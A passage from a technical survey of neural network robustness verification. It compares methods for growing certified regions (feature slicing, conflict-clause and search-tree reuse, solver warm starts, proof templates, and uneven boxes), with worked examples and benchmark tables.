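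| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny, brightness | 100% in 8 min | 100% in 32 min | 89% in 61 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny, saturation | 98% in 6 min | 100% in 21 min | 96% in 69 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny, hue | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny, lightness | 93% in 65 min | 17% in 83 min | 52% in 71 min |

Averaged over all 14 combinations of network and feature, VeeP proved at least 96% of the maximal diameter in 29 minutes. Lazy splitting proved 74% in 54 minutes, and uniform splitting proved 73% in 62 minutes. In half of the combinations, lazy splitting also proved at least 98%, and VeeP's only advantage was that it was 1.3 to 6 times faster.

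On the two largest networks, ResNet18 and AlexNet, the runs used eight processors with a three-hour limit, and the averages cover only ten images. VeeP proved at least 96% of the maximal diameter in 98 minutes, while lazy splitting proved 44% in 160 minutes. For lightness on AlexNet, VeeP proved 93% and lazy splitting 3%.

The percentages reached within a time limit depend on that limit, so the researchers also let every method run to completion on ResNetTiny and AlexNetTiny with brightness and saturation perturbations. VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as lazy splitting and 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting.

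In the same experiment, VeeP took 1.2 times as long as an ideal greedy baseline that used the fastest next slice at every step. The researchers found these slices by grid search and did not count the search time. Another sequence can take less time than this baseline, because choosing the fastest next slice can leave a remainder that is slow to verify for its size. For example, if a query for a slice of size δ takes 10·exp(δ/0.3) seconds and the target is 1, the greedy choice is three slices of 0.3 and one of 0.1, which take 95.5 seconds in total, while three equal slices take 91.1 seconds.

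The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from the fitted curves. Uniform splitting keeps one slice size, and lazy splitting adapts only by halving the parts that fail. The baselines did not include a simple rule that doubles the slice after a success and halves it after a failure. In the example with a target of 1 and query times of 10·exp(4δ), doubling from 0.01 takes seven queries and 146 seconds if none fails. VeeP would take about 129 seconds, including its two preset slices, if its first estimate of β were exact. Over a longer range the doubling rule would do worse, because it does not account for running time and would keep enlarging slices past the size where velocity peaks.

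Both formulas are also empirical. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen checked them on verifiers that use linear approximations, whose running times and bounds usually change smoothly with the diameter. A complete verifier with branch and bound can take seconds on one slice and time out on the next, in which case the two most recent queries would be a poor basis for prediction.

### Later methods and exact alternatives

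*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) applies the idea of velocity to balls around many images. Its verifier, BaVerLy, groups images that activate similar neurons. It analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer and the whole group together after that. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy uses the solver's answer to identify one ball that may not be robust, checks that ball alone, and continues with the rest. A larger group saves more time if the proof succeeds but also makes more neurons unstable, so group size involves the same trade-off as slice diameter.

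BaVerLy keeps a probability distribution over the velocity of each group size instead of fitting a curve. It draws one value from each distribution and uses the size with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, occasionally tries sizes that have done poorly, in case the early results were unlucky. It assumes nothing about how velocity depends on size, but it gets little information about a size without trying it, whereas VeeP can jump to a diameter it has never tested. BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the balls one by one. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen suggest grouping the slices of a feature neighbourhood in the same way. The procedure would then have to choose several slices before knowing whether the first one passes, and the work on any slices beyond the critical diameter would be wasted.

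*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) also studies brightness and contrast, but it considers all inputs at once and fixes the range of change in advance, so there is no proven region to extend.

Tighter bounds on how a feature changes each pixel can reduce the need for splitting. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, compute piecewise linear bounds for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and resolve up to 32% more cases than earlier methods. VeeP could also use such bounds to allow wider slices, but it was tested only on colour features.

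Much faster bound computation makes slice size less important. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, which splits the input region and computes DeepPoly bounds for a median of 6.27 million parts per second, 5.4 times the rate of auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for such bounds. Given 25 seconds for each of 80 stability properties of a neural quadrotor controller, Scepter proved 68 on which auto_LiRPA timed out. Because the controller is small, the processor can handle many parts at once, whereas VeeP must finish each slice before choosing the next. On a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, a single slice takes much more computation, so the number of slices still matters.

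Slicing may be unnecessary for brightness alone. A brightness change moves the image along a straight line in input space, and so does a contrast change as Elboher and colleagues define it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method, ExactLine, that cuts such a line into pieces so that a ReLU network is exactly linear on each piece. It works layer by layer. On a piece where all earlier layers are linear, each neuron's value before ReLU is also linear, so it crosses zero at most once. ExactLine cuts the piece at each crossing and passes the smaller pieces to the next layer.

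Every score is linear on the final pieces, so the lowest margin on a piece is at one of its ends. Running the network at these ends shows whether the whole range is robust, and the first piece where the margin turns negative contains the critical diameter. The calculation needs no relaxation or δ_min. However, the number of pieces can become very large in deep networks, and varying two features produces a plane instead of a line. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen did not compare VeeP with ExactLine, so it is unclear which would be faster on their brightness tasks.

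### Why slicing does not work for noise

For an image with n pixels, the perturbation has n dimensions, and 2n boxes, one per face, cover the shell between the max-norm balls of radius r and r + h around x₀. In each box, one coordinate of the perturbation lies between r and r + h or between −(r + h) and −r, and every other coordinate ranges from −(r + h) to r + h.

Covering the region between the old ball and the larger one takes at least 2n boxes if no box overlaps the old ball's interior. Two boxes with disjoint interiors are separated along some coordinate, so each new box must lie entirely beyond one face of the old ball. The centre of each of the larger ball's 2n faces lies beyond only the matching face of the old ball, so each centre needs its own box.

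Each of the 1,568 queries for a 28 × 28 image is almost as hard as a query about the whole new ball. If r = 0.09 and h = 0.01, a face box leaves 783 pixels with their full range of 0.2 and restricts one to a range of 0.01. A first-layer neuron whose weights all have the same size then has a range only 0.12% narrower than over the whole ball. Nearly all unstable neurons remain unstable, and their triangle relaxations hardly shrink. A single query about the whole ball repeats the part already proven, but it replaces all the face queries.

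Slicing can still help when noise accompanies a feature. If the noise radius is fixed, a procedure can slice only the brightness range and include the full noise in every slice. The layer that Elboher and colleagues use for brightness allows this because the pixel inputs can vary along with the brightness neuron. The number of slices depends on the brightness range and on how wide a slice the verifier can prove with that much noise, not directly on the number of pixels.

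## Reusing earlier runs when the radius changes

Successive queries in a search over radii differ only in the size of the ball, but a verifier that starts from scratch each time has to bound and split many of the same cases again. If it has ruled out a combination of neuron states at one radius, it can safely reuse that result at any smaller radius, but the result may not hold at a larger one. This limits reuse when a procedure is trying to enlarge the proven region.

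### Which results carry over

Suppose a verifier has shown that no input within distance R of x₀ combines certain neuron states with a negative margin. The same is true for any smaller radius r:

1. Take any input within distance r of x₀ that has those neuron states.
2. It also lies within distance R, because r < R.
3. So its margin is not negative.

The argument doesn't work in the other direction, because the earlier query did not cover the inputs between r and R. In the proof for the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, the case "first neuron inactive" closed with a margin of at least 0.2. At ε = 0.6 the ball also contains (0.55, −0.6), where the sums entering the neurons are −0.05 and 1.15. The first neuron is therefore inactive and the margin is 1 − 1.15 = −0.15, which is a violation. The case "both neurons inactive" contains no violation at any radius, because the margin is 1 wherever both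 neurons output 0.

Other facts about the whole ball behave in the same way:

| Fact established at ε = 0.4 | At ε = 0.3 | At ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The sum entering the first neuron is at most 0.8 | true | false: it is 1.2 at (0.6, 0.6) |
| The two outputs add up to at most 0.8 | true | false: they add up to 1.2 at (0.6, 0) |
| No violation has the first neuron inactive | true | false: (0.55, −0.6) |
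| No violation has both neurons inactive | true | true |

Elsaleh and colleagues state the condition more generally. Results carry over from one query to another on the same network if the second query's input region lies inside the first's and every output that violates the second query's property also violates the first's. The condition also covers slices of a feature neighbourhood. If a slice fails and the procedure tries a smaller one from the same starting point, the smaller slice lies inside the failed one, so the verifier can reuse its earlier results. If a slice succeeds, the next one covers new inputs, so nothing carries over.

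### Conflict clauses

Elsaleh and colleagues added this kind of reuse to the verifier Marabou. Whenever branch and bound closes a case, the verifier records the neuron states that define the case as a conflict clause, a combination that cannot occur together with a violation. The proof for the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4 closes three cases and so records three conflicts:

- first neuron inactive
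- both neurons active
- first neuron active, second inactive

Each neuron's state is a true-or-false variable, so a SAT solver can reason about the conflicts. This is a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. The method works as follows:

```
1. at the start of a query at radius r:
       load the conflicts recorded at radii above r into the SAT solver
2. for each case, compute bounds
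3. if the bounds close the case: record its states as a new conflict
4. otherwise, pass the neuron states known in this case to the SAT solver
       contradiction with the conflicts:  close the case
       some further state is implied:     fix that state
5. if the case is still open: split it
```

The known states in line 4 include both those settled by the bounds and those fixed by splits, so an old conflict can close a case that the search reached through different splits.

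A conflict can imply a neuron's state. Suppose the verifier has inherited the conflict "both neurons inactive" and is working on a case where the first neuron is inactive. Any counterexample in this case must have the second neuron active, so the verifier can replace that neuron's triangle relaxation with its exact equation without losing a counterexample. This may tighten the bound without a split.

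If a query at radius 0.3 inherited all three conflicts from the proof at 0.4, the SAT solver would find a contradiction before any splitting. The first conflict requires the first neuron to be active, and the other two then exclude both states of the second neuron. This would prove robustness at 0.3, but the proof at 0.4 already implies it because the smaller perturbation region lies inside the larger one. A search that has proven robustness at 0.4 would therefore not test 0.3.

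A search over radii therefore never uses conflicts from successful proofs. The useful conflicts come from larger radii at which the verifier found a counterexample or ran out of time. If the verifier finds a counterexample immediately, as it does on the two-neuron network at ε = 0.6, it produces no conflicts. A query that times out may produce many, because the verifier has been closing cases for the whole time limit.

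The example search with ε* = 0.053 found violations at five radii from 0.2 down to 0.05625, proved robustness at 0.05, and timed out at 0.053125. The next query, at 0.0515625, can reuse conflicts from all of these runs except the proof at 0.05. The query after that, at 0.0546875, can reuse conflicts from the five runs that found violations, but not from the timeouts at 0.053125 and 0.0515625, because those radii are smaller.

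The order in which radii are tried also affects which conflicts can be reused. A search that raises the radius in fixed steps can never reuse a conflict from an earlier query, because each query is larger than all the earlier ones. A search that works down from a large radius can reuse conflicts at every step, and bisection can do so at some steps. Small upward steps can still be the fastest schedule when failed queries take very long, so a user may have to choose between avoiding failed queries and reusing the conflicts they produce.

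In the experiment by Elsaleh and colleagues on 1,000 MNIST images, conflict reuse lowered the average time per search from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The number of searches that reached the target precision rose from 160 to 185, but more than 80% still missed it.

On average, each search recorded 107.4 conflicts, but inherited conflicts closed a case or fixed a neuron's state only 8.2 times. These few events can still save a lot of time, because closing a case near the top of the search tree removes everything below it. They may be rare partly because the verifier does not shorten the conflicts. A conflict with ten states closes a case only if all ten are present, even if two of them would be enough to rule out a violation. Elsaleh and colleagues leave finding minimal conflicts to future work because it would take extra computation.

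Splitting the input region gave a larger gain. In 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the verifier halved the widest input range after each timeout and passed its conflicts to the queries on both halves. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Each new query lies inside the one that timed out, so all the conflicts from that query remain valid, whereas a search over radii can reuse only some conflicts from earlier queries.

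### Starting from the old tree

When the radius grows, the old conclusions may be false, but the old splits may still be a good way to divide the problem. The leaves of a finished proof's search tree are its final cases, and together they cover every possible input at any radius. In the two-neuron network, the three cases are that the first neuron is inactive, that only the first is active, and that both are active.

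A verifier can therefore start the larger query from these leaves. It computes a new bound for each leaf and splits further where the bound is too low. It doesn't rely on any conclusion from the earlier run, so the result is sound even if the old tree is a poor choice.

After the proof at ε = 0.4, proving a query at 0.45 takes three new bounds, all equal to 0.1. Starting from scratch takes five, because the verifier first tries the whole query and the case where the first neuron is active, and can't prove either with a single bound.

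A binary tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so starting at the old tree's leaves skips L − 1 bounds, just under half the size of that tree. On the network with ten pairs of neurons, radii 0.44 and 0.45 need the same tree, so reuse lowers the number of bounds at 0.45 from 13,121 to 6,561. If the previous proof was at 0.40, its tree has only 243 leaves, all of which need further splitting at 0.45, so reuse skips just 242 of the 13,121 bounds, or less than 2%. Tree reuse therefore suits a schedule of small steps, which is also the schedule that cannot use conflicts.

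In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) developed tree reuse for changes to the network rather than the radius. Their tool, IVAN, re-verifies a network after its weights change slightly, for instance when a developer rounds them to save memory. The tree records only which neurons the verifier split, so the verifier can reuse it on any network with the same architecture. Ugare and colleagues prove that if the weights change by less than a certain bound, the new network needs exactly the same tree.

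IVAN also prunes the tree before reusing it. It measures how much each split raised the bound in the earlier run, removes splits that helped little, and keeps one of the two subtrees below each removed split. The pruned tree still covers every input, so pruning is also sound. In an example with four neurons, verification from scratch requires computing nine bounds, starting from the old leaves requires five, and starting from the pruned tree requires three. Pruning is what lets tree reuse save more than half of the bound computations. The average speed-up was 2.4 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times on the ACAS Xu networks.

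*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) applies a simpler version to a fixed network whose input region changes. Its algorithm, FAVEX, looks for a set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer as long as they stay fixed, even if every other pixel changes by up to ε. It frees further pixels, often one at a time, and uses the verifier to check whether the answer can now change. The radius stays the same, but the region gains dimensions, and each query starts from the leaves of an earlier one.

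On a network with 100 ReLU neurons, tree reuse reduced the average time per image from 477 to 275 seconds for traffic signs and from 198 to 111 seconds for CIFAR-10. These speed-ups of 1.7 and 1.8 times are close to the twofold maximum for reuse without pruning, although the times also include the search for counterexamples. Reuse made almost no difference on convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLU neurons. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many neurons to choose from, a split that helped in one query is unlikely to help in the next.

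FAVEX starts from scratch instead of reusing the tree if the number of stored leaves exceeds a limit. When testing pixels one at a time, it also discards the leaves after a timeout, because De Palma and colleagues expect reusing them to lead to further timeouts. A search over radii would have the same problem near ε*, where a timed-out query can leave a very large unfinished tree.

Reusing the search for counterexamples helped more. FAVEX stores the input that came closest to changing the answer and, in the next query, varies only the newly freed pixels around it. This reduced both times further, from 275 to 55 seconds and from 111 to 25 seconds. De Palma and colleagues tested it only at a fixed radius, but a similar method could work when the radius grows. On the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, one of the inputs with the lowest margin is (0.4, 0). Scaling it to the new radius of 0.6 gives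 (0.6, 0), which is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network.

A verifier could also combine tree reuse with conflict clauses. For a new radius inside the bracket, it would start from the tree for the largest proven radius and apply conflicts from failed queries at larger radii, which may close some of the tree's leaves. The combination is sound because both steps are sound.

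### Warm starts in a general-purpose solver

Bosman and colleagues (2026) rely on the solver to reuse earlier runs. They use SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver that can start a new problem from the search tree and other results of an earlier one, which is called a warm start. Unlike IVAN and FAVEX, SYMPHONY can also keep the old bounds in a form that adapts to the new radius.

For example, in the case "both neurons active" at ε = 0.4, the margin is 1 − 2x₁, and applying the multiplier 2 to the constraint x₁ ≤ 0.4 shows that the margin is at least 0.2. At another radius the constraint becomes x₁ ≤ ε, and the same multiplier gives a margin of at least 1 − 2ε. The solver can store the multiplier and substitute the new radius to get the new bound.

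The general rule comes from the theory of linear programming. Suppose the solver minimises cᵀx over all x ≥ 0 with Ax = b. If y is a list of multipliers, one per constraint, and Aᵀy ≤ c, then

cᵀx ≥ (Aᵀy)ᵀx = yᵀ(Ax) = yᵀb.

So yᵀb is a lower bound, known as a dual bound. The condition on y does not involve b, so if b changes to d and everything else stays the same, yᵀd is a lower bound for the new problem. Each leaf of the search tree has its own multipliers, and the lowest leaf bound holds for the whole query.

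On the two-neuron network, all three leaves of the proof at ε = 0.4 give the bound 1 − 2ε. This bound is non-negative up to the critical radius, ε = 0.5, so the proof also holds for every radius up to that point. Beyond 0.5 the stored bounds are negative, and the solver must continue searching from the leaves.

Bosman and colleagues solved each query from scratch and again with a warm start from a query at another radius for the same network and image. The table lists the average times for the target, which is the second query in each pair.

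| Source → target | Network | Pairs | From scratch (s) | Warm start (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust → robust | mnist-net | 968 | 538 | 16 |
| Robust → robust | mnist-net_256x2 | 648 | 730 | 83 |
| Robust → robust | mnist-net_256x4 | 164 | 503 | 21 |
| Robust → timeout | mnist-net | 30 | 3,600 | 877 |
| Robust → timeout | mnist-net_256x4 | 140 | 3,600 | 341 |
| Violated → timeout | mnist-net_256x2 | 21 | 3,600 | 512 |
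| Violated → violated | mnist-net_256x2 | 120 | 142 | 731 |

When the network was robust at both the earlier and the new radius, warm starts reduced the average time by 89% to 97%. These averages exclude another 67 such runs that crashed. The 191 queries in the timeout rows had run out of time from scratch, but all of them finished after a warm start.

It is unclear how many timeouts warm starts can resolve in general. The baseline had 474 timeouts, and the experiment was designed to pair each one with the nearest solved radius where one exists, but the results include only 191 such pairs. Bosman and colleagues conclude that warm starts, including those from other images and networks, solved 300 of the 474, but the rows of their results table total 255. If the missing pairs failed, the success rate is well below the 100% that the timeout rows suggest.

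Warm starts between violated radii took five times as long on average and were slower in 116 of 120 cases. It is unclear which radius these runs started from. In their setup, Bosman and colleagues describe robust pairs as going from a smaller radius to a larger one and violated pairs as going from a larger to a smaller one. A search needs these directions, since nesting already gives the answer in the opposite ones. But when discussing the results, they describe the violated pairs as starting from the smaller radius.

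The warm start was slower even though, if the setup is right, all facts from the larger radius were still valid. SYMPHONY may have been slower because it had to work through a large inherited tree before reaching a counterexample that a fresh search finds quickly. Bosman and colleagues advise caution because these queries were already short. A search can also avoid some of these queries by checking whether the stored counterexample already lies within the smaller radius.

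### Constants that depend on the radius

The dual bound relies on the matrix A staying the same. Bosman and colleagues treat a change of radius as changing only the input limits, which would leave A unchanged. But a mixed-integer program also contains big-M constants, which limit how large a neuron's value can be, and tight big-M constants depend on the radius.

For a neuron whose sum z lies between −M and M, a standard encoding uses a variable s that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

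v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ M·s,  v ≤ z + M(1 − s).

On the two-neuron network, the tight value is M = 2ε, which is 0.4 at ε = 0.2. If the solver keeps M = 0.4 when the input limits change to ε = 0.6, the encoding caps each neuron's output at 0.4. The encoded margin is then at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the solver returns "robust". The network actually violates the property, for example at (0.6, 0), but the encoding excludes this input because both neurons output 0.6 there.

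Constants fixed at a small radius are not generally valid at a larger one. Recomputing them for each radius keeps the encoding correct but changes A. Bosman and colleagues note that the stored bounds and cuts (extra constraints that a solver derives to speed up its search) may then be invalid, although the tree remains usable. Cuts can also be wrong at a larger radius even if A stays the same. For example, "the two outputs add up to at most 0.8" is a valid cut at ε = 0.4, but it would exclude every counterexample at ε = 0.6.

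Bosman and colleagues convert the constraints that encode the network's choice of class, setting the constant M to the variable's upper limit in the exported problem, or to 100 if it has none. They do not discuss whether the constants in their experiments were valid across radii. An upper limit from a smaller radius could be too low for a larger one, and 100 is safe only if the variable can never exceed it.

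The large savings are another reason to check the results. Starting from the old leaves avoids computing at most half the bounds, so a 97% reduction must come mostly from something else. Stored multipliers could explain it, because updating a bound takes far less time than solving a linear program. Invalid cuts or constants could also make a query look easier than it is. Queries that timed out when run from scratch have no answer to compare against.

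A search can avoid the problem by computing the constants once, for the largest radius it might test, and using them throughout. They are then valid at every smaller radius and A does not change, but the bounds are looser at small radii. The search would also have to discard cuts whenever the radius grows, unless they were derived without using the input limits. Alternatively, it can use warm starts freely and then verify the largest radius reported robust again from scratch. Because the balls are nested, that proof also covers all smaller radii.

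### Sharing proofs between similar queries

Another form of reuse skips the later layers of the network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies templates. A template is a box of neuron values at an intermediate layer for which a verifier has already proven that every point in the box leads to the right answer. For a new query, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer. If the box formed by these bounds fits inside a template, the query is robust, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

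On the two-neuron network at ε = 0.1, interval bounds put each neuron's output between 0 and 0.2. The last step of the proof would still succeed if both outputs ranged from 0 to 0.5, so the verifier can store this wider box as a template. At ε = 0.2, the bounds are 0 and 0.4, which fit inside the template. At ε = 0.3, the upper bound rises to 0.6 and the bounds no longer fit, although the network is still robust at that radius.

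Das and colleagues show why templates often fail. A neuron that is unstable in any query a template covers must also be unstable in the template. When the queries have different unstable neurons, a template that covers them all has so many that the verifier can no longer prove anything from it. Balls around one input largely avoid this problem because, with interval bounds, the unstable neurons at the largest radius include those at all smaller radii. But a template wide enough for the largest radius is at least as hard to prove as the query at that radius, so with interval bounds templates can save time but cannot increase the certified radius.

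Templates are also unlikely to save time in a search over radii. In the cost model of Das and colleagues, a template used after layer 3 of a 7-layer network can save at most four sevenths of each query, or about five full queries over a nine-query bisection. Making the template must take less time than that. But the usual method for making one begins with a binary search for the largest ball that the verifier can prove, which is the same result that the search over radii is meant to find.

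Templates are more useful when there are many queries of similar size about one image. Das and colleagues tested them on up to 75,000 queries per image, each allowing a different set of pixels to change. Reuse at fixed layers made verification up to 1.9 times as fast on some networks but slowed it by about 10% on average on networks where few queries fitted the template. Their tool, FastCert, first tries templates on 200 sample queries and turns them off if they are unlikely to help. This reduced the average slowdown to 1.6% and raised the largest speed-up to 2.1 times.

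## Growing a region unevenly or by the number of changed pixels

A ball allows the same change in every coordinate, so it must stop growing once the most fragile coordinates have used up the margin, even if the others could safely change much more. A box with a separate bound for each coordinate can keep growing in the others. For images, a region can also limit how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes, in which case its radius is a whole number.

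### One bound per coordinate

If the reference input is the origin, a linear classifier with margin m(x) = 1 − 10x₁ − x₂ has a lowest margin of 1 − 11ε in the ball of radius ε, so ε* = 1/11, or about 0.09. At that radius, x₁ accounts for ten elevenths of the lost margin. If only x₂ changed, it could change by 1 before the margin reached zero, which is eleven times its limit in the ball.

If each coordinate xᵢ can change by up to its own bound εᵢ, the lowest margin in the resulting box is 1 − 10ε₁ − ε₂. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) measures the size of such a box by the product of its bounds, which is proportional to its volume. The product is largest when each coordinate uses half the margin, at ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.5. This box has an area of 0.1, about three times the ball's 0.033.

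The same calculation works for any linear classifier with n inputs, weights wᵢ and a margin of m₀ at x₀. The ball's radius is m₀ / Σ|wᵢ|, and the box with the largest volume has εᵢ = m₀ / (n|wᵢ|). The geometric mean of these bounds is the radius of a ball with the same volume, so it can be compared with ε* directly:

(geometric mean of the εᵢ) / ε* = (arithmetic mean of the |wᵢ|) / (geometric mean of the |wᵢ|).

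The ratio is 1 when all the weights are the same size and grows as they become more unequal. In the example, it is 5.5/3.16 = 1.74. If a 784-pixel image has weights of 10 for half its pixels and 1 for the other half, the ratio is also 1.74, but the box has about 10¹⁸⁸ times the volume of the ball. Volumes in high dimensions exaggerate the difference, so an average bound is easier to interpret.

A box can also have different limits above and below x₀. On the two-neuron network, lowering x₁ never reduces the margin, but the ball still extends only 0.5 in that direction. If inputs range from −1 to 1, the network is robust on the box −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5, −0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5, which has 1.5 times the ball's area.

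### Maximal and largest boxes

A robust box is maximal if raising any single bound would admit a violation. For the linear classifier, this is true of every box with 10ε₁ + ε₂ = 1, so there are infinitely many maximal boxes. Four of them are:

| ε₁ | ε₂ | Area | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the ball. It is already maximal here, meaning only that it cannot grow further without shrinking somewhere, and another box has three times its area. Which box is largest depends on how size is measured. The third row has the largest area, but the fourth has the largest average width because all the margin goes to x₂ and no change is allowed in x₁.

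A larger uneven box therefore doesn't replace the ball. The third box excludes inputs with x₁ = 0.09, which the ball includes. A user can keep both results, since the union of two robust regions is robust. But the smallest box containing both regions may not be robust. With ε₁ = 0.09 and ε₂ = 0.5, the margin falls to −0.4.

### Growing a box with differentiable bounds

Searching for the critical radius means varying one number, so bisection works. A box for a 784-pixel image has 784 bounds, or 1,568 if the upper and lower limits differ, and the search has to decide which ones to raise. Liu and colleagues use a verifier that computes linear bounds on the scores by formulas. Its result is a differentiable function of the εᵢ (except at isolated kinks), so its gradient shows how much raising each εᵢ would weaken the proof. The method is:

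```
1. start from an initial box
2. repeat a fixed number of times:
       change the εᵢ by gradient descent to increase the volume,
           with a penalty if the bounds don't prove robustness
       adjust the weight of the penalty
3. while the bounds don't prove the box robust:  multiply every εᵢ by 0.99
4. return the box
```

Step 2 may end with a box that is slightly too large. Step 3 shrinks it until the verifier proves it robust, so the result is sound even if the optimisation went badly.

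Liu and colleagues compared these boxes with balls certified by the same verifier, for networks with and without adversarial training. The table gives averages over the test images, using the geometric mean for each box. Pixel values range from −1 to 1. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and hidden layers | Training | Ball | Uneven box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 300 | Conventional | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
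| MNIST, 3 × 300 | PGD | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | Conventional | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | PGD | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, 3 × 1,024 | Conventional | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN, 3 × 1,024 | PGD | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

A single radius understates robustness most for the adversarially trained networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on fewer pixels and ignore many others, whose bounds can grow with little reduction in the bounds of the rest. This explanation matches the linear formula, where unequal weights give a high ratio.

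They also found that boxes around different images have similar shapes. On the MNIST networks in the table, the average cosine similarity between two images' lists of bounds was 0.977 with conventional training and 0.996 with PGD, compared with about 0.75 for random lists. They propose using this common shape as a starting point for new images. A search could also fix the shape and vary only its scale. The boxes would be nested, so bisection and the timeout rules would work as they do for balls.

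### Growing a box with an exact verifier

Because those bounds are loose, the boxes usually stop well short of any real violation. *VeNuS* (2022) gets directions for expansion from the verifier in two ways. One treats the verifier as a black box, so it works with any verifier, and the other extends an existing verifier to compute gradients. The resulting regions were on average 1.28 times as wide as the balls and contained 10⁴⁰⁷ times as many distinct images. They were also on average 2.49 times as wide as the regions from another tool for uneven regions. If these averages cover the same cases, the other tool's regions were narrower than the balls, so the verifier's precision matters at least as much as the region's shape.

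*Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) combines a gradient search with a mixed-integer solver, which can find the exact minimum margin in a box of inputs but provides no gradient. The solver also returns the weakest points, which are the inputs in the box with the lowest margin. The network is differentiable at almost every input, so the paper's system, MaRVeL, uses the gradient of the margin at a weakest point to determine which sides of the box can move without lowering the minimum.

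```
1. start with a box that contains only x₀
2. find the lowest margin in the box and the weakest points
3. robust:    store the box
   violated:  return to the last robust box and freeze each side
              that had to move for the box to include a counterexample
4. if every side is frozen, or growth has stalled:  return the last robust box
5. move the free sides a small step to increase
       size + λ · (lowest margin);  go to 2
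```

The weight λ balances size against safety. MaRVeL lowers λ when the box grows too slowly or a query fails. It also freezes sides that reach the edge of the input range.

In one run, the input was (0.075, 0.93), with both coordinates limited to [−1, 1]. By step 25, the box had reached the upper limit of x₂. At step 89, it included a counterexample at (0.88, 0.649), so MaRVeL froze the right and lower sides. A second counterexample at step 90 froze the left side. The final box was [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1], which extends 0.8 to the right of the input but only 0.01 to the left. The best possible box was 7% wider on average.

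Freezing every side involved in a counterexample can stop growth too early, though small steps limit the loss. Suppose the linear classifier's last robust box had bounds (0.05, 0.49) and the next attempt is (0.06, 0.5). The corner (0.06, 0.5) is a counterexample that lies beyond both old bounds, so MaRVeL freezes both, although ε₂ could still rise to 0.5. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that freezing the fewest sides that exclude all the counterexamples found leads to a maximal box, provided the solver is exact and the steps are small enough. In practice this took many more failed queries, and with a one-hour limit the less restrictive rules they tried gave boxes at most 80% as wide as MaRVeL's.

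MaRVeL also limits the solver to 100 seconds per class and encodes at most 200 neurons per layer exactly. Relaxing the other neurons doesn't threaten soundness, but the time limit could. A solver that stops early has a proven lower bound and a best solution found so far, which may be above the true minimum. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen write that MaRVeL takes the current best solution at the limit and that soundness is unaffected, but this is true only if the robustness check uses the proven lower bound.

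On the two-dimensional dataset, MaRVeL's boxes had 93% of the optimal average width, compared with at most 26% for two earlier methods, one of them by Liu and colleagues. On larger inputs, MaRVeL's boxes were about five times as wide as the earlier methods' boxes. The table gives average widths over 50 inputs per network, to separate the effect of the verifier from that of the shape.

| Dataset and number of neurons | Ball, linear bounds | Uneven box, Liu and colleagues | Ball, mixed-integer solver | Uneven box, MaRVeL |
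|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| MNIST, 100 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| MNIST, 200 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.068 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 500 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, 800 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

In every row, the stronger verifier's ball is wider than the weaker verifier's uneven box. Over all 12 networks tested, MaRVeL's boxes were 2.6 times as wide as balls verified with the same solver. This measure favours MaRVeL, which maximises the average width and may narrow the ranges of fragile pixels to widen others.

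MaRVeL's main drawback is its running time. On the fully connected networks, it took 34 minutes per input, about 20 times as long as the earlier methods. Stopping at the first failed query reduced this to 8 minutes, but freezing sides and continuing instead made the boxes 1.8 times as wide.

### Changing at most t pixels

A few-pixel attack can change up to t pixels to any valid values. The ball of radius t contains every image that differs from x₀ in at most t pixels. These balls are nested too, so a proof at t = 3 also covers t = 1 and t = 2. The search needs no precision δ because a proof at t and a counterexample at t + 1 give the critical radius exactly.

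If the attacker's choice of pixels is known, the region is an uneven box. The chosen pixels have their full range and all the others have a bound of zero. Since the choice is unknown, the proof has to cover every set of t pixels. (Smaller sets lie inside these.) A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so for t = 3 the number of sets is

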